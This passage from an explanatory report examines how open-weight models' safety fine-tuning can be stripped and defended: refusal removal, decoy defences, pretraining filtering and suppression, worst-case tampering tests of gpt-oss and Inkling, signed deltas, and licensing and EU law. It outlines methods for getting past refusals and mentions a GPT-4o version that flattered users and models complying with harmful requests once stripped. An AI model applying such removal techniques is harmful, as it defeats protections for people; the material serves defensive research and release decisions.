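A harmless experiment shows that the simulation ties the behaviour to the attack. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a marker phrase. When the training simulated refusal removal, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies from the intact model and 99.98% after a real removal. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before removal and 0.14% after.

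Fool's Gold passed its preset tests on seven of eight models. After removal, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests had a flaw serious enough to make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. The smallest increase was on gpt-oss-20b, whose answers were already seriously flawed 45% of the time without any decoys. On the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, only 20% of answers had such a flaw.

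This protection does not show up in the usual scores, so an evaluator who relied on StrongREJECT would conclude that the defence had failed. On the StrongREJECT requests closest to weapons and other dangerous goods, the altered Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with Fool's Gold and 0.79 without it. But among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% were seriously flawed with the defence, compared with 38% without it.

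An attacker who compares many answers to the same request can recover some of the correct information. Russinovich found that 64 answers were enough to reconstruct a complete, correct procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Outside information is a bigger problem. When he repaired the altered Qwen3-14B with material from another model, the share of seriously flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. The decoys also don't activate when someone gets past the refusals with a prompt, because the weights are then unaltered.

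The decoys could also harm innocent people, who may download a version that another user has modified and get confident falsehoods with no warning. A wrong answer about a dangerous procedure can be more dangerous than the right one. Russinovich's audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed ones. He does not claim to have shown that the decoys are safe enough to deploy.

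Fool's Gold is the only one of these designs whose hardening starts as a small delta. Russinovich trains it as LoRA adapters and merges them into the weights before release. Publishing the adapters separately would not protect the model, because recipients would also need the original, and he states that a public clean copy "voids the defense". He therefore limits the method to first releases.

A developer could still put the decoys in a joint delta for a pretrained base, as long as it never published the ordinary chat version. An attacker with the base would then have no clean copy of the chat model. But the base would still contain all the correct information from pretraining, and the attacker could instruction-tune it, so the decoys would protect only what the model learned after pretraining.

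### Putting the safeguard in the base

Filtering the pretraining data avoids this difficulty, because removing the refusals can't reveal what the base never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list and could then use a small classifier to choose which ones to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of pretraining documents. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data and found no loss of unrelated ability. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

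The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best hardened unlearning methods, which train a finished model to lose specific knowledge, withstand only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them.

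Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to scramble the model's activations on harmful text. This helped when the information was in the prompt, but no combination they tested survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

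Filtering has to cover the delta's training data too, because a joint delta trained on unfiltered scientific text could teach the model what the developer had kept out of the base. Filtering also helps little with requests that need no special knowledge, such as requests for abusive or harassing content, and refusals are still the main protection against those.

How hard it is to teach the missing knowledge again is in dispute. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text and then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried adding suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The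 table gives the number of tokens needed, in millions:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering whole documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest model was about 20 times harder to retrain after suppression than after document filtering alone. Suppression barely affected how well the model predicted general text, though the model did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression on the largest model.

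In absolute terms, none of these barriers takes much training data to overcome. Undoing suppression in the largest model took 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 20 billion or so used to pretrain it. Overcoming filtering alone took 0.10 million, far fewer than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve quickly as the model picks up the vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested expert knowledge. The models also differed greatly in size, and medicine is a much broader subject than theirs.

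The low number still supports the warning in the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). A developer who filters the data can't assume that the material's absence makes the model tamper-resistant, and needs to measure how quickly the model can relearn it. Filtering also has to happen before the base model is public, so it can't help a developer who wants to ship a safer delta for a model that people have already downloaded.

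## What can a distributor test, and what protection is left?

No published hardening method stops a determined recipient from removing the safety fine-tuning, so a distributor needs to find out before release what such a person could make from the file. The distributor also needs to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests when honest recipients use it.

### Six versions to compare

One set of tests can answer both questions if the tester runs it on six versions of the model. The example below uses a joint delta on a pretrained base, and all the figures are invented.

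| Version (invented figures) | Harmful requests answered | StrongREJECT score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base alone | 55% | 0.22 | 42% |
| 2. Base with the exact delta | 3% | 0.02 | 70% |
| 3. Base with a one-bit delta | 9% | 0.07 | 66% |
| 4. Base with 80% of the delta | 4% | 0.03 | 69% |
| 5. Base alone, after tampering | 90% | 0.60 | 44% |
| 6. Base with the delta, after tampering | 95% | 0.84 | 68% |

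Comparing version 2 with versions 3 and 4 shows the effect of delivery. Compression lowers safety by 6 percentage points and ability by 4. If the tester used 300 harmful requests, the standard error of the 6-point difference is about 2 points, so the loss is probably real. With 100 requests, the standard error would be more than 3 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The 1-point difference for the partly applied delta is within the noise with either number of requests.

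The difference between versions 1 and 2 is the effect of omitting the delta. A recipient who omits it gets a model that answers 52 percentage points more of the harmful requests but scores 28 points lower on ability. Most of the answers are poor, as the StrongREJECT score of 0.22 shows.

The difference between versions 2 and 6 shows the effect of selective removal. The score rises by 0.82 and ability falls by 2 points, so the attacker keeps 26 of the 28 points of ability that the delta added (93%).

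The delta itself adds 0.24 to the harm score, the difference between version 6 (0.84) and version 5 (0.60). A tester who instead compared version 6 with the untouched base would get 0.62, and would attribute to the delta harm that an attacker could already get by tampering with the base.

For a safety delta, versions 5 and 6 should be nearly the same because the base model already has the useful abilities. The tester can therefore focus mostly on delivery.

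The last two rows depend on how hard the tester tries. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tampering tests necessary before an open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. They describe such tests as giving an upper bound on what a model could do, but the true worst case can be worse than anything the tester found, because other attacks may succeed where the tester's failed. A qualified evaluator should run these tests and keep the altered copies private.

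There is no agreed way yet to test how well safety fine-tuning withstands attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says researchers variously measure the size of an attack in tokens, training steps, compute or effort, which makes results hard to compare. It also notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A distributor would do better to report the attack's cost in money and the skills it required.

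### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The most detailed published example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

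They trained one copy only to stop refusing. It refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its ability on benchmarks such as a graduate-level science exam. Since this copy had no extra training in biology, it is the clearest evidence so far that selective removal works on a large model trained to reason.

Two more copies had additional training, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in cybersecurity. The biology results show why testing the released model alone is not enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, while the biology copy scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%. The copy stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a closed model with its own refusals removed,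 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528.

The extra cybersecurity training achieved little because the original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. On professional-level competition problems, Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical on a private machine, but they would be hard to make unnoticed against a live system.

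OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered copies stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues tampered with gpt-oss but compared it with other open models largely as released, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is a safer error than making it look less dangerous. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were basic, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

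One result counts against data filtering. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. O'Brien and colleagues had much better results with filtering, but they removed the material far more thoroughly.

A delta's distributor would need test results for the base model alone and for the base model after tampering, neither of which OpenAI reported. OpenAI didn't release a base model, though an outside researcher soon made the smaller gpt-oss model behave much like one.

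### Has anyone done the same since?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. There is now at least one more, Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

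Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The card gives no scores for these versions. It reports StrongREJECT results for the intact model and eight others, on a reversed scale where 100% is safest. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%. Scores this close barely distinguish the models, and they don't measure what happens after tampering.

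### What a delta still does for people who want it

Most recipients never alter a model's weights, and for them a working safety delta makes the model refuse harmful requests by default. Tse and colleagues argue similarly that the filters developers place around a model still prevent accidents and deter people with little skill, even though anyone with the weights can switch them off.

A separate delta also makes updates quicker. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, then restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do the same for every downloaded copy of gpt-oss, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. A distributor of deltas can publish a corrected file of perhaps 80 MB instead of a whole model, but each recipient has to install it. The same file may also restore refusals that a customer's own fine-tuning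 has weakened, though such repairs have had uneven results.

These recipients can use a digital signature to check whether they have the right files. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs the list of hashes with its private key. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the list covers the base, the delta, the chat template, the system prompt and the scale factor, the check will catch a wrong base, a damaged download or a missing safety file before the model answers anything.

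Signing the merged result is harder. Adding a full delta at a fixed precision should give the same bits everywhere, so the developer can publish the hash of the sum. With a LoRA adapter, different processors may round the product BA slightly differently, and a correct merge could fail the check. In that case the recipient also needs a short behavioural test, such as 50 requests the model should refuse and 50 it should answer. A signature also can't show that the delta works, because the check will pass even if the developer signs an adapter full of near-zero numbers.

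A signature also can't make anyone run the delta. The signature check runs on the recipient's own machine, and the recipient can delete it or ignore the result. Games consoles can refuse unsigned software only because the manufacturer controls the hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a similar approach, locking models to secure hardware, as likely to be useful only in niche cases. Locking would be pointless for a public base model, because the unlocked copies would still run on ordinary machines.

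A company that rents access to a model can show a customer a correctly signed delta on its disk and still run the base model without it.

### How common is removal?

In the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. That is about 0.3% of the site's 2 million or more public models.

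The figure is a count of labels, so it leaves out altered models without such a tag and probably includes many copies of the same model in different formats. It doesn't show how well the removal worked or how many people use the results, but it does show that a hostile recipient often doesn't need to alter anything. Tse and colleagues stress that once one skilled team has stripped a model and uploaded it, people without those skills can download it. Someone could do the same with a joint delta by removing the refusals and publishing the merged weights, and the people who downloaded those would never have to handle the delta.

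Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has only stopped refusing requests isn't necessarily designed for any of those things, so most of the 6,500 may well comply with the policy. In early October the company took down one model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Others with similar marketing stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about the difference.

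The people he interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering the resulting models to everybody. The developer of one removal tool replied that a model without refusals simply answers questions. Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction underlies many of these models, said he felt "a bit torn".

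Woodward's distinction seems right for large models, where removal still takes expensive hardware and some expertise. For small models, a takedown offers very little protection.

### What licences and the law require

Under model licences, someone who removes refusals has few obligations. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy, and Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling under the same licence. Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify and redistribute the files, provided they include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. A person who uploads a version without refusals therefore has to disclose that the files were changed, but not that the model has stopped refusing. Thinking Machines Lab recommends that users put filters around Inkling but does not require it.

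Other licences are stricter. Meta's licence for the original LLaMA, for example, forbade users to circumvent protections in the model. But Tse and colleagues note that re-uploaded derivatives don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. Under that definition, someone who re-uploads another person's unchanged model under its original name doesn't seem to be a provider, and neither does someone who alters a model at home without sharing it.

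Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. It exempts models under a free and open-source licence from both duties if the weights and certain other information are public, but duties on copyright and on summarising the training data still apply. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, those that present a systemic risk, according to *Recital 104* of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers of those models also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

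Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but rarely does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model, and even then the new provider's duties are limited to the modification. Alpaca's fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the processor time used to pretrain its base model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, so a third would be 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The wealthy attacker in OpenAI's tests might just reach the threshold, but someone who only suppresses the model's refusals would use far less compute.

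That result is odd because compute is supposed to be a proxy for a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", in the words of the Commission's guidelines as quoted by PYMNTS, a financial news site. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could greatly increase its risk while using almost no compute. Under the compute threshold, the person who publishes the modified model would still have no duties as a provider, although ordinary criminal law applies to whatever anyone does with it.

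### Should the delta be public?

Withholding a safety delta would protect almost nobody, because attackers already have the base model and would lose very little. It would leave honest users of that model without the refusals the delta adds. Publishing the delta also helps research by letting outsiders see exactly which weights the safety training changed.

A joint delta is a harder decision because it also adds abilities. Thinking Machines Lab argues that people should be able to shape the models they work with, and that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run them will be concentrated in a few companies. Tse and colleagues list more practical benefits: hospitals and other users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model themselves, and security teams can run a model on their own systems during an attack.

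The main argument for withholding the added abilities is that a developer can open a closed model later but can't take back an open one. Thinking Machines Lab is enthusiastic about openness but takes this argument seriously. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in April 2026 and wrote working exploits for them. Defenders could use an open model with that skill to fix their systems, and attackers could use it against everyone who hadn't fixed theirs. The company is unsure which side would gain more and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

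A developer can also release the abilities in stages. It could publish the pretrained base but run the joint delta only on its own servers, give access to vetted security teams first and the public later, and release the delta file once the evidence supports doing so. Each stage gives defenders time to learn from the model, but also gives access to more people who might misuse it. If the stages take too long, other models will have overtaken the one defenders are studying.

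Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a full release is acceptable only if the risk is acceptable for both the model and its stripped variants. In the invented table, version 6 is therefore the one to judge, and version 5 shows how much of the harm was available anyway. If the two are close, there is little reason to withhold the delta. If version 6 is much more capable in a field such as biological weapons, the developer should keep the added abilities on its own servers, however well version 2 refuses harmful requests.

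In 2026, Z.AI gave security partners early access to its GLM-5.3 model and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This staged release gave defenders a head start but did not make the model's refusals more durable. Stokel-Walker reports that in September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.
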